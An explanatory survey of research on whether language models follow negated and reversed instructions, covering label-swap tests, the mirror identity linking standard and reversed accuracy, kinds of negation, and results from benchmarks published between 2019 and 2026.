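# Testing whether language models follow negated and reversed instructions

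## Why reverse an instruction

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. It responds to what a user types, called the prompt, and most prompts contain an instruction. Researchers usually test whether a model follows instructions by giving it ordinary requests, such as translating a sentence or picking the correct option in a quiz. Since about 2022, a smaller line of research has used reversed instructions, which change what counts as the correct output by asking for a wrong option, the opposite label, or something that is not X. The tester then checks whether the model's output changes to match.

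### One film review

Suppose a prompt consists of an instruction to classify a film review as positive or negative, followed by the review "A warm, funny film that earns its ending." The model has to choose between two fixed labels, "positive" and "negative", and the true label here is "positive". Random guessing would be right half of the time, so the chance level is 50%.

The model also has a prior, a learned tendency to give a certain answer regardless of the instruction. Part of this prior comes from the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word of existing text. In that text, "warm" and "funny" tend to go with praise. A model that has had only this stage of training is called a base model. Developers then usually add instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*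 (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) describes the aim as a model that also follows instructions, tasks and formats that were not in its training.

Instruction tuning can also strengthen the prior, because the training pairs nearly always ask for the true label. Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superfluous Instruction* that FLAN, a widely used collection of instruction templates, contains only positive instructions. A model trained on thousands of film reviews, each followed by its true sentiment, could learn to write the sentiment after any film review, almost regardless of the instruction.

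Now the model outputs "positive". It may have done so because the instruction asked for the sentiment, or it may give the sentiment of every film review under almost any instruction. With this instruction, both explanations predict the same output for every review, so testing more reviews would show how well the model classifies sentiment but not whether it follows the instruction. Statisticians call this an identification problem: two explanations fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of standard benchmarks in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, because a model may do well on them by memorising favourable responses.

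The solution is to keep the review and change the instruction. One of the prompts that Farajidizaji and Raina use reads "Classify the sentiment of the following text, then return the opposite sentiment." A model that follows this instruction should now output "negative". If it outputs "positive", it has given its usual answer against the instruction, which is called a reversion. Since the review is the same in both prompts, any difference in the output comes from the instruction. The standard prompt is still needed to show whether the model can classify the review.

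### Ten reviews and three models

A test might use ten reviews, five positive and five negative, with one negative review so deadpan that it reads as praise. Standard accuracy is the share of reviews that a model answers correctly under the standard instruction. Reversed accuracy is the share for which it gives the answer required by the reversed instruction.

Under the standard instruction, an obeying model labels nine of the ten reviews correctly and mistakes the deadpan one for praise. Under the reversed instruction, it outputs the opposite of each of its own judgments, so it again gets nine right and one wrong. A habitual model makes the same ten judgments but outputs the same labels under both instructions, so it gets nine wrong under the reversed one. It gets the deadpan review right by accident. The true label is "negative", so the reversed instruction calls for "positive", which the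 model outputs because it mistakes the review for praise. A guessing model gets about five right under each instruction.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Reversed accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Habitual | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Guessing | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

A tester has to report accuracy on both the standard and the reversed instruction, because the obeying and habitual models have the same standard accuracy, and the habitual model and the guesser have the same average. Random guessing would get at most one of ten reviews right only about 1% of the time, so the 10% accuracy on the reversed instruction suggests that the model can classify the reviews but is giving the opposite of the requested answer.

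The habitual model's 10% follows from its 90%. With two labels, every output is right under exactly one of the two instructions. If the outputs stay the same, each review therefore counts towards one accuracy and never towards both. Writing *S* for standard accuracy and *R* for reversed accuracy, a model that ignores the reversal has

*R* = 1 − *S*, and so (*S* + *R*) / 2 = 1/2.

This is the mirror identity, and it holds whatever the model's standard accuracy. Among models that ignore the reversal, the better classifier therefore gets the lower reversed accuracy. A model with 60% standard accuracy gets 40% reversed, and one with 95% gets 5%. So reversed accuracy can fall as models grow and improve, even if none of them has become worse at following instructions.

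A slightly longer formula covers models that change some of their answers. Let *a* be the share of all reviews that the model labels correctly under the standard instruction and then changes, and *b* the share that it labels wrongly and then changes. Each change of the first sort gains a right answer under the reversed instruction and each change of the second sort loses one, so

*R* = 1 − *S* + *a* − *b*.

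The habitual model has *a* = *b* = 0. The obeying model changes every answer, so *a* = *S* and *b* = 1 − *S*, and the formula gives *R* = *S*. The average is 50% whenever *a* equals *b*, which is also true on average for the guesser, which changes half of the answers at random. An average of 50% therefore does not prove that a model ignored the reversal, even though ignoring it always produces that average.

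A real model can come very close to the habitual case. Farajidizaji and Raina tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on 1,066 review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes. They compared only each model's scores for the words "positive" and "negative", so every output was one of the two labels, as the identity requires. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), had a standard accuracy of 82.46% and a reversed accuracy of 16.73%, an average of 49.6%. The 27-billion-parameter model reached 92.03% and 85.96%, an average of 89.0%.

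Even the small model did not repeat its answer on every review. It kept 93.57% of its correct labels. This implies that in every hundred reviews, it changed about five correct labels and about six wrong ones, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Borderline reviews, where almost any rewording might change the label, would produce this pattern.

The identity also holds for multiple-choice questions with four options, provided any wrong option counts as right under the reversed instruction. Guessing then gives 25% standard and 75% reversed accuracy, which again average to 50%. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2022) found averages of about 50% across nine datasets and concluded that the models treated opposite prompts as identical. The identity fails when only some wrong answers count as right under the reversed instruction. For example, if the model has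 to return twice the solution of a sum, ignoring the instruction gives a reversed accuracy near zero, however good the model is at sums.

### Three ways to reverse a task

A tester can negate the prompt, as Jang and colleagues did when they changed "Complete the sentence with the appropriate ending" to ask for "an inappropriate ending". Nearly all of the prompt still looks like the familiar task, and one small negative element reverses it. The model has to give that element enough weight to override the rest of the prompt, and then find an answer that fits the new description, and there may be several.

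A label-swap instruction states the reversal explicitly, such as "Output 'negative' if the review is positive, and 'positive' if it is negative." The model has to classify the review, apply the mapping, and write a word whose ordinary meaning contradicts its own classification, but it does not have to interpret a negation. Li and colleagues built their tests from mappings like this.

The tester can also leave out the reversing instruction and instead put example reviews with swapped labels in the prompt. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) did this with 16 examples per label. The model has to infer the rule from the examples and follow it instead of the plain meaning of the words. Failure is harder to call disobedience, because nobody gave an instruction to reverse the labels and a careful human reader might take the swapped labels for mistakes.

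A model can have one of these abilities without another. Li and colleagues found that large instruction-tuned models could flip the labels on some tasks when given an explicit instruction. They contrast this with the finding that such models could not effectively learn a label flip from examples.

### Intrinsic instruction-following

All these tests are meant to measure intrinsic instruction-following, which means doing what the instruction says regardless of how familiar the request is. Establishing that a model does this requires comparing its score on a request that is common in the training data with its score on one that is rare, while keeping the two requests as similar as possible in other respects.

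Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied the same logic to reasoning. They altered a background condition in each of eleven tasks, for instance by asking for addition in base 9 instead of base 10. A model with a general procedure for addition should do about as well in either base. GPT-4 and the other models they tested mostly stayed above chance on the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. So a model can have some general skill and still depend partly on the familiar version of a task.

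Their study also addresses two objections that apply equally to reversed instructions. The altered task might be harder, so they tried to pick versions of similar difficulty. The model might not have understood the changed condition, so they added a much simpler question that depends on it, such as which number comes after a given number in base 9.

For film reviews, reversing a label adds a step, which could easily explain a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85%. It could not explain a drop to 10%, because difficulty pushes a model's answers towards chance, and 10% is far below chance. The objection about comprehension is harder to dismiss. A model that fails to process the word "opposite" will produce the same outputs as one that processes it but follows its prior anyway, so accuracy alone does not distinguish them.

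A model that mislabels film reviews on request may have little practical use. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of 1,012 questions that go against training conventions, acknowledges that such requests need not be useful in themselves. It compares them to IQ test questions, which people don't meet in daily life either. The comparison is only as good as the evidence that these scores predict how models handle unusual requests that people really make. The benchmark does separate models that look similar on other tests. On its English requests for deliberately incorrect answers, scores ranged from 0% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 93.91% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

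### Where the tests came from

The earliest versions of the test contained no instructions. BERT, a Google model from 2018, fills in missing words, so researchers gave it sentences with a blank to see how "not" affected its choice. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) took 72 short sentences from a 1983 study of human brain responses and compared the probabilities BERT gave to a true ending and a false one. Both sizes of BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in 100% of the affirmative sentences, such as "A robin is a", and in 0% of the negated ones, such as "A robin is not a". They preferred "bird" to "tree" with or without "not", and did the same with the other sentences, which makes this the clearest case of the mirror identity.

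On a few more natural sentences, such as one about how difficult smokers find quitting, the larger BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in every negative case. Ettinger suspected that such statements are just more common in the training text. The 0% should not be taken as a general measurement of BERT. The test sets were tiny, and when *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) extended the negation set from 18 sentence pairs to 750, it found BERT quite sensitive to negation.

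In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) used a much larger set of 42,867 negated sentences. BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "cannot". They concluded that models do not distinguish negated sentences from positive ones, which is a little strong for their data. Excluding birth dates, where the outputs were often nonsense, the larger BERT's top word was the same for between 13% and 54% of the pairs, depending on the type of fact. Stronger evidence is that the ranking of all candidate words barely changed. They also showed that BERT could learn negation. After training on labelled true and false sentences from a small artificial world, it classified unseen ones with 100% accuracy.

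The problem persists in models newer than BERT. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models repeat their answer in 37–71% of cases when the prompt is negated, for example answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) did much to move research from negated sentences to instructions. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 prompt templates for the task of judging whether one passage implies another. Some templates were sensible, some irrelevant and some misleading. In most cases, models learned the task as fast from irrelevant templates as from sensible ones. T0++, an instruction-tuned model, reached 78% accuracy without examples, both when given a proper question and when asked "Is that grammatically correct?"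 All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the second prompt would always have answered "yes" and matched the implication labels only 52.7% of the time.

Webson and Pavlick thought the models were not simply ignoring their prompts, because templates with no added text did far worse. Something in the wording helped, even when its meaning was wrong for the task. Suzuki and colleagues later found that wording can also hurt regardless of its meaning. Telling a 20-billion-parameter model to answer without generating unrelated "questions", which should change nothing, cut its score on a broad knowledge test from 53.1% to 18.0%.

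The grammar prompt was a flawed test because the instructed task and the habitual one had the same answer on about half of the items. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, fixed this by choosing only items on which the two answers were opposite. They also gave the items to people, which the earlier work had not done. People mostly followed the misleading instruction as written. T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, tended to judge implication instead, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern, though its results varied a lot between prompts.

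The difference mostly disappeared with irrelevant prompts. When a remark about Middle English inflections replaced the instruction, people still judged implication and scored 0.79, while the models scored 0.67 to 0.83. People also fall back on a habit when they have no usable instruction, so only items where the instruction and the habit conflict count against a model.

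## Writing negated prompts

Changing a single word in a prompt can reverse the task. The choice of word and its position affect the result, and some negated prompts that look simple can be read in two ways.

### One question, two prompts

Suppose the standard prompt is "Choose the correct answer. Which of these animals lays eggs: a hen or a horse?" Changing only "correct" to "incorrect" makes "a horse" the right output. Linguists call two sentences that differ in one element a minimal pair.

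The tester could negate the question instead: "Choose the correct answer. Which of these animals does not lay eggs: a hen or a horse?" The right output is again "a horse", but it is now a true answer, whereas the first version asks for a false one. A model that nearly always gives true answers could pass the second version and fail the first, so testers should score the two separately.

English grammar often makes it hard to write a minimal pair. "Who influenced Darwin?" becomes "Who did not influence Darwin?", which has two extra words and a different form of the verb. Yoon and colleagues, who built a large benchmark of negated questions, therefore also changed the standard question, to "Who did influence ...?" The word "never" avoids the problem, because "Who never influenced Darwin?" keeps the original verb. But "never" also adds a reference to time. Valladolid, where the Spanish court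 sat from 1601 to 1606, is a right answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" but a doubtful one to "What is never the capital of Spain?"

Longer questions raise the issue of scope, the part of the sentence that the negation applies to. For example, "What is the capital of the country that borders Portugal?" can be negated in two places. Asking "What is not the capital of the country that borders Portugal?" rules out Madrid and reverses the question. Asking for the capital of "the country that does not border Portugal" changes which country the question is about. Yoon and colleagues used grammatical analysis to find the right verb to negate and discarded questions whose scope they could not settle.

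### Kinds of negation

Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) sort the many ways to negate in English into five main kinds in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*. The examples in this table are all prompts for the same output.

| Kind | How it negates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentential | A separate word such as "not" or "no" | Give an answer that is not correct. |
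| Affixal | A prefix or suffix such as "in-" or "-less" | Give an incorrect answer. |
| Exclusion | A word such as "besides" sets something aside | Give any answer besides the correct one. |
| Implicit | A word with a negative meaning | Avoid the correct answer. |
| Contrasting | One of a pair of opposites | Give the wrong answer. |

A model that follows instructions should treat all five wordings alike, so a test that uses only one may be measuring how well the model handles that wording. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports that most work on improving models' handling of negation has kept to "not", "n't" and "never". The paper's collection has 214 negative expressions. Of these, 167 use a prefix or suffix, and most of those are rare.

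Tan and Blanco gave several models extra training in predicting whether the next sentence of a text would contain a negation. Training on negative prefixes and suffixes raised the larger BERT's accuracy on a reading test from 46.8% to 50.1%, while training on single words such as "not" raised it to only 48.3%. This small difference is evidence about what to train on, but it doesn't show which wording an untrained model will handle best.

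A negative prefix also doesn't always mean the same as "not". An unhappy ending is sad, while an ending that is not happy might be neutral. This difference rarely matters with two fixed options, but in an open-ended task it changes which answers are correct.

### "Incorrect" against "not correct"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) compares negation by prefix ("incorrect") with negation by "not" ("not correct"). The study gave 29 models short puzzles about words such as "probably" and "must". In one puzzle, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the question is "Is it correct that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The right answer is yes. The negated versions begin "Is it incorrect that" and "Is it not correct that", and the benchmark counts "no" as right for both.

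Across all 29 models, accuracy averaged 52.3% with a prefix and 33.6% with "not", and 25 of them did better with the prefix. The gap was largest in some of the strongest models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 78.5% right with the prefix and 17.5% with "not".

Sonnet 4.6 scored 17.5% on yes/no questions, far below chance, so it was probably interpreting them as a different question. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that ...?" can also be a request for agreement, as Hasan and colleagues acknowledge. On that reading, the answer is the same as if "not" were absent.

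Of the 15 puzzle templates Hasan and colleagues used, 11 describe valid inferences and four describe invalid ones. When the question had no negation, Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99.4% of the valid inferences and 35.2% of the invalid ones, or about 82% "yes" answers overall. It answered "yes" to 84.5% of the "not" questions, close to the rate we would expect if it read them as requests for agreement or overlooked "not". Many English speakers might do the same, but Hasan and colleagues did not test people.

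The second reading can't explain everything. "Is it not probable that ...?" invites agreement in the same way as "Does it not follow that ...?", yet the models averaged 56.5% on the first and only 29.2% on the second. The position of "not" therefore matters too, though it is unclear why. All these figures are for more or less immediate answers, because the researchers turned reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, wherever a model allowed it.

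The prefix is therefore the safer choice for a yes/no question. However, the 18.7-point gap may not apply to instructions. "Give an answer that is not correct" cannot be a request for agreement, so "not" may cause much less trouble in instructions.

### How many answers become right

When a reversed instruction asks for a wrong answer and any wrong answer counts, random guessing scores 50% with two options and 75% with four. Suppose a model that follows the instruction scores 90%, and one that gives the right answer out of habit scores 10%. With two options, both scores are 40 points from chance. With four, the second model is 65 points below chance, but the first is only 15 points above it. Four-option items are therefore good for detecting the habit but rather poor for confirming that a model follows the instruction.

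An open question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" has almost unlimited right answers. "Banana" is one of them, so the tester needs to check as well that the answer is the right kind of thing. The original question may also have more than one true answer. If a footballer later became a coach, a model that first answers "footballer" and then answers "coach" when asked what the person's occupation was not has changed its answer but is still wrong. Yoon and colleagues guarded against this in one of their sources by keeping only questions with a single answer.

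### The 2022 experiments

Jang and colleagues ran an early large-scale test of negated prompts. They sampled 300 items from each of nine datasets and wrote a standard and a negated prompt for each dataset. All nine negated prompts use an adjective with a negative prefix, such as "incorrect", "inappropriate" or "unnatural", and none uses "not". On three datasets (ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and Lambada), several options count as right under the negated prompt.

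Jang and colleagues list four questions on the page for their code, *negated prompts for llms*. They asked how model size affects performance on negated prompts, how instruction tuning affects it, whether examples or further training would help, and how far the models fall short of people. To study size, they tested two families of base models, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They also tested two instruction-tuned models, T0 and InstructGPT. Finally, they tried putting solved examples in the prompt and training models further (fine-tuning) on negated prompts.

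Jang and colleagues report that every type of model did worse on negated prompts as it got larger, which they call an inverse scaling law. But the average of standard and reversed accuracy stayed at about 50%, so by the mirror identity the reported decline reflects the ordinary improvement in standard accuracy with size. Models of every size seem to have largely ignored the negation, and the larger ones were better at finding the correct answer, which they should have avoided.

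The failure is still real. In a model that obeyed both prompts, reversed accuracy would have risen with size along with standard accuracy.

Fine-tuning produced a zero-sum trade-off, in which the models gained accuracy on negated prompts and lost it on standard ones. This shows that they could produce wrong answers on request, so a lack of ability cannot explain the earlier failure. But they seem to have replaced a habit of giving right answers with a habit of giving wrong ones. Training on negated prompts alone always rewards wrong answers, so a model can learn to give them without relying on the word "incorrect" in the prompt. Training on both the standard and negated versions of each item would make the word matter, because it would be the only clue to which answer earns the reward.

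The use of base models limits what the study shows about instruction-following. In the training text of GPT-3 and OPT, the right answer usually follows a quiz question, so these models' low reversed accuracy reflects how they predict text. T0 and InstructGPT are a fairer test because they were instruction-tuned. They failed in the same way, so a lack of instruction tuning cannot fully explain the results. Instruction tuning was also much less extensive in 2022 than it is now. One later model scored above 90% on the *Inverse IFEval* requests for deliberately wrong answers.

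### Three 13-year-olds

For comparison, Jang and colleagues gave three of the nine tasks to three 13-year-olds. Each task had 50 standard items and 50 negated ones, with no item in both sets. Across the two prompts, the children averaged 31.3 points higher than the models. The models averaged about 50%, so the children must have averaged a little over 80%.

The set of 300 items is small but large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the 31-point gap. With that many items, chance would move an average near 80% by only four or five points either way. The average of 81% also means that the children responded to the negation, because it is possible only if, in every hundred answers, about 62 more change from right to wrong than from wrong to right when the prompt is negated.

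The small number of children matters more. Three are enough to show that a 13-year-old can do the task, but too few to show how many 13-year-olds could do it or which of them would misread the prompt. Six of the nine tasks have no human score. Using different items for the two prompts was a sensible way to stop the children from remembering an answer and reversing it, but it also makes it impossible to count how often a child repeated an answer.

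The children also knew they were taking a test. A child who reads "choose the incorrect answer" on a test sheet has good reason to think the wording is deliberate, while a base model has no comparable reason. The gap between them therefore partly reflects their circumstances, as well as their ability.

### A larger benchmark in 2026

Yoon and colleagues negated questions rather than instructions. They took material from six existing benchmarks, two each on facts, logical reasoning and images, and negated every question in four ways, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". This produced 126,756 examples, of which 105,048 passed their checks. Most questions appear several times in different forms, so there are far fewer separate questions than examples.

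Their main measure is the answer change rate, the share of originally correct answers that change when the question is negated. They also checked whether a changed answer was still the right kind of thing, such as a city when the question was about a capital.

| Model | Answer change rate | Changed answers of the right kind | Accuracy on original questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 87.2% | 39.3% |
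| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1% | 94.3% | 32.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.0% | 93.4% | 32.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4% | 96.8% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 95.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.9% | 96.6% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 95.3% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% | 97.8% | 44.8% |

When the prompt was negated, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer slightly more than half the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time. When the models did change their answers, they nearly always chose a suitable one. Llama and OLMo take only text, so their averages leave out the two image benchmarks.

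These averages weight each source equally, although PopQA, a set of factual questions, supplied 37,426 examples and SynthWorlds, a set of reasoning problems, supplied only 840. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 both had their lowest scores on SynthWorlds, 31.6% and 34.9%. Without it, their averages would be about 51% and 65%. The overall pattern would stay the same, but the exact ranking of models isn't very reliable.

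The choice of negative word also affected the results. On 150 of the 400 factual questions in one analysis, Gemma 3 12B repeated its answer under some forms of negation and changed it under others. A tester who used only one form would have counted many of these questions as clear passes or clear failures.

Across the six open models, Yoon and colleagues found that, on average, models repeated their original answer to a negated question more often when they had given that answer a higher probability. The strength and shape of this relationship varied by model. The finding is surprising at first, because a model with a clear answer for the capital of Spain should be better able to avoid naming it. One explanation is that a strong prior is harder to override. But a model that gave its original answer a low probability might also change it after almost any rewording, whether or not it processed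 the negation. Adding a harmless word, as in "What is officially the capital of Spain?", would show how often this happens. Subtracting that rate from the rate of changed answers under negation would better estimate the effect of "not".

The models also tended to give certain answers to negated questions. A model that tends to answer "Paris" when asked which city is not the capital of a given country will do well on Spain and badly on France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also their most common answer to negated questions. This comparison is partly circular, because repeated answers count towards the tally used to identify the most common answer. A tester can still reduce the problem by using questions with many different original answers.

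### How the questions and answers were checked

GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models under test, also judged whether each negated question was valid. It checked the grammar, whether the negation was clear, and whether the negation applied to the whole original question (its scope). About 17% of the examples failed at least one check, nearly all of them on scope, and "never" accounted for 84% of the scope failures.

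Three of the researchers then judged 240 examples themselves. Their majority judgment on scope matched the model's in 84.6% of cases. All three agreed with one another in only 77.1% of cases, largely because they disagreed about "never". So the remaining "never" questions are probably the least reliable part of the benchmark.

GPT-5.6 Luna also graded the answers, including its own. In a check on 240 answers from Gemma 3 12B, Luna agreed with the human majority 98% of the time on whether an answer was a repetition. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain the high repetition rates, although the check did not cover Luna's grading of its own answers.

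Whether the models reasoned before answering is a bigger uncertainty. A model that writes a chain of thought first may notice "not" and reject its initial idea. Yoon and colleagues do not report whether any of the models did this. They state only that the open models always chose the most probable next word. Their results for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 therefore cannot show how these models would do with reasoning switched on.

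### The odd-question objection

Hardly anyone would need to ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" A reader could easily take it for a slip, perhaps with "not" typed for "now", and answer "Madrid". If models do this, their repeated answers reflect a sensible guess about what the user meant. In 2022, Jang and colleagues similarly conjectured that models treat the negative word as a grammatical error.

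The validity check does not address this objection. Yoon and colleagues told the judging model to assess grammar, "not naturalness or pragmatic plausibility", so odd questions passed if they were grammatical. They also did not ask people to answer the questions, so it is unknown how often a person would answer "Madrid".

People sometimes repair odd sentences. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, asked people and models about sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender." The 14 people in the final analysis answered correctly on 92% of the implausible sentences and 95% of the plausible ones. When they did sums at the same time, these figures fell to 75% and 82%. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini also relied more on plausibility when given sums.

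The experiment did not test negation, but it suggests that attentive people usually take a sentence literally, even when it is absurd. That makes repetition rates of 37–71% look high for simple repair. But Emura and Sugawara asked explicit questions about what each sentence meant, which gives readers a reason to pay attention to the wording, whereas a lone question about Spain does not.

Older evidence suggests that natural wording matters a lot. BERT handled Ettinger's natural negated sentences well, but Ettinger also wrote a few less natural ones, and neither size of BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in any of them. BERT was completing text, with no user whose intentions it could infer, so unnatural wording can cause failures even when no one has asked a question.

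The 1983 experiment behind Ettinger's test measured people's N400, a brain response that is larger when a word is unexpected. The response did not adjust to "not" in sentences like "A robin is not a bird." People, like language models, may first react according to the familiar association, even if their considered answer doesn't follow it.

Some of the 2026 results are hard to explain by the oddness of the questions alone. "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" is as strange as the question about Spain, yet Claude Sonnet 5 changed 73.7% of its answers on the benchmark with the shirt question and only 34.9% on SynthWorlds. If the model were simply repairing the question by treating "not" as a slip, the two rates should be closer. Such repair probably accounts for some of the repeated answers, but no published figure shows how many.

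As a simple control, the tester could put the sentence "Each question is worded exactly as intended" before both the standard and the negated question. This removes the suspicion of a slip without hinting at the negation. If a model repeated 52% of its answers without the sentence, as GPT-5.6 Luna did, but 10% with it, most of its original failures would have been repairs. If it still repeated about half, the objection would be much weaker. People should also answer the same questions with and without the sentence, to provide a comparison for the model's rate of repair.

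Giving the question a purpose would make it even less odd, for example "I am writing a quiz and need a wrong option. Name a city that is not the capital of Spain." But this version is also easier because "wrong option" repeats the reversal, so a model that overlooked "not" could still answer correctly.

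## Telling the model to swap the labels

A model that fails a negated prompt may have missed the word "not" or treated it as an error. Both are less likely with a label-swap instruction, because it gives the required output for each class. Li and colleagues test models with such instructions and call the method verbalizer manipulation. A verbalizer maps a task's true classes to the words that the model must output.

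### How the test works

The tester writes one prompt for a dataset with two classes, then changes only the two output words. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2025), which reused the test, prints the film-review prompt in full. The prompt first gives the model the role of a helpful assistant that judges the sentiment of film reviews. Two rules then set the output word for positive reviews and the output word for negative reviews, and another sentence forbids any other output. The prompt ends with the review and "Answer:".

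Li and colleagues used 12 verbalizers in three groups. For film reviews they were:

| Group | Output for a positive review | Output for a negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | positive / 1 / yes | negative / 0 / no |
| Neutral | foo / bar / sfo / lax / lake / river | bar / foo / lax / sfo / river / lake |
| Unnatural | negative / 0 / no | positive / 1 / yes |

Natural labels agree with the model's prior and unnatural ones contradict it. Neutral labels, such as the airport codes "sfo" and "lax", are unrelated to the task. Li and colleagues classed "1" for a positive review as a natural label because they expected models to associate 1 with "positive", and their results on small models supported this.

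They used nine datasets. Three concern sentiment or emotion in film reviews (SST-2), financial phrases and Twitter messages. Three concern inference, meaning whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI, SICK and RTE). Two concern whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing (MRPC and QQP), and one concerns whether a description of a film is subjective or objective. With 100 items per dataset and 12 verbalizers, there are 10,800 prompts.

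### Why "foo" and "bar" matter

Suppose a model gets 90% with natural labels and 50% with unnatural ones. It may be unable to attach any new word to a class, or it may fail only when the word already means the opposite. The neutral labels separate these explanations because the model still has to apply the same two rules, but "foo" and "bar" don't contradict them. If accuracy with neutral labels is also about 50%, the model has trouble with new labels in general, but if it is about 90%, the model has trouble only when a label's usual meaning contradicts the rule.

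Each neutral pair appears in both orders, so the effect of a model's tendency to write "foo" roughly cancels out.

A model that keeps using the usual labels out of habit also scores differently on the two groups. With swapped class names, it still writes a permitted word, and by the mirror identity it scores 10% if its standard accuracy is 90%. With neutral labels, it scores 0%, because "positive" is never a right output. A tester should therefore count outputs outside the permitted pair separately from wrong choices within it.

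*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2025) shows that the form of a label can matter a lot even when its meaning doesn't contradict anything. Lim and Lim gave 20 instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and asked for only the label of the right option. The models averaged 63.06% when the labels were numbers, 42.16% when they were letters, and 32.62% when they were Roman numerals. One 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama fell from 80.60% with numbers to 8.40% with Roman numerals, although it answered only about 700 of the questions.

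Most of this loss seems to come from invalid outputs. On a harder version of the test, 98.81% of outputs were permitted labels when the options were labelled with numbers, against 51.22% with letters and 44.12% with Roman numerals. Dividing average accuracy by these shares gives an accuracy among permitted labels of roughly 36%, 44% and 46%. So when the models wrote a permitted label, they chose at least as well with letters and Roman numerals as with numbers. This comparison is rough because the stronger models also tended to write permitted labels more often.

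Lim and Lim accepted only an exact match with the right label, which probably makes the effect look larger than it is. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 scored 0.00% with letters and 63.56% with numbers. A model that can answer most of the questions would hardly score zero by choosing wrong letters, so it must have been writing something other than a bare letter. Adding three solved examples to the prompt produced no statistically significant improvement on average. But the form of the label made little difference for some models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores with the best and worst forms were only 1.19 points apart.

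### Results from 2023

Li and colleagues published the final version of their paper in June 2024, but the main experiments used the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They also used older OpenAI models and three open families, Flan-T5, Vicuna and OPT-IML. All the models were instruction-tuned, and the main tests included no solved examples.

Larger models generally did better with both natural and neutral labels. Models of up to 30 billion parameters did worse with neutral labels than with natural ones, but ChatGPT, GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, davinci-003, did almost equally well with both. The strongest models of the time could therefore use an arbitrary word as the label for a class when instructed to.

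ChatGPT scored 11.8 points lower with unnatural labels than with natural ones, and GPT-4 scored 15.7 points lower. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML scored well below 50% with unnatural labels, which suggests that they reverted to the natural labels rather than being confused.

Of the three unnatural verbalizers, swapping 1 and 0 was easiest for the largest model in each family, swapping "yes" and "no" was harder, and swapping the class names themselves was hardest. With swapped class names, ChatGPT and GPT-4 averaged about 50%.

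The swapped class names may account for most of GPT-4's 15.7-point loss. If accuracy fell from 90% to 50% on swapped names and stayed at 90% on the other two unnatural verbalizers, the average across the three would fall by about 13 points. A tester who wants to know whether a model can override its prior should therefore look at the class names first, because swapped digits may barely conflict with that prior.

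### Two opposite results in one average

The paper's abstract describes GPT-4 as struggling "to perform better than random guessing" with the hardest labels. This is true of the average over nine datasets but misleading about its performance on some of them. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the class names were swapped.

| Dataset | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
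| SST-2 (film reviews) | +1 | −5 |
| SICK (inference) | −96 | −99 |

On film reviews, both models followed the instruction almost perfectly. GPT-4's loss of five reviews in 100 is small enough to be chance.

On SICK, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 99 points when the labels were swapped. With 100 items, it must have gone from 100% to 1% or from 99% to 0%. The average of its standard and reversed accuracy was therefore 50.5% or 49.5%, almost exactly what the mirror identity gives for a model that ignores the swap. GPT-4 kept writing "entailment" when it was told to write "contradiction" for pairs in which one sentence entails the other.

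Such extremes can average out to about 50%. For example, a model that scored 90% on five datasets and 5% on four would average 52%. A model that guessed on every item would have about the same average but need a different remedy.

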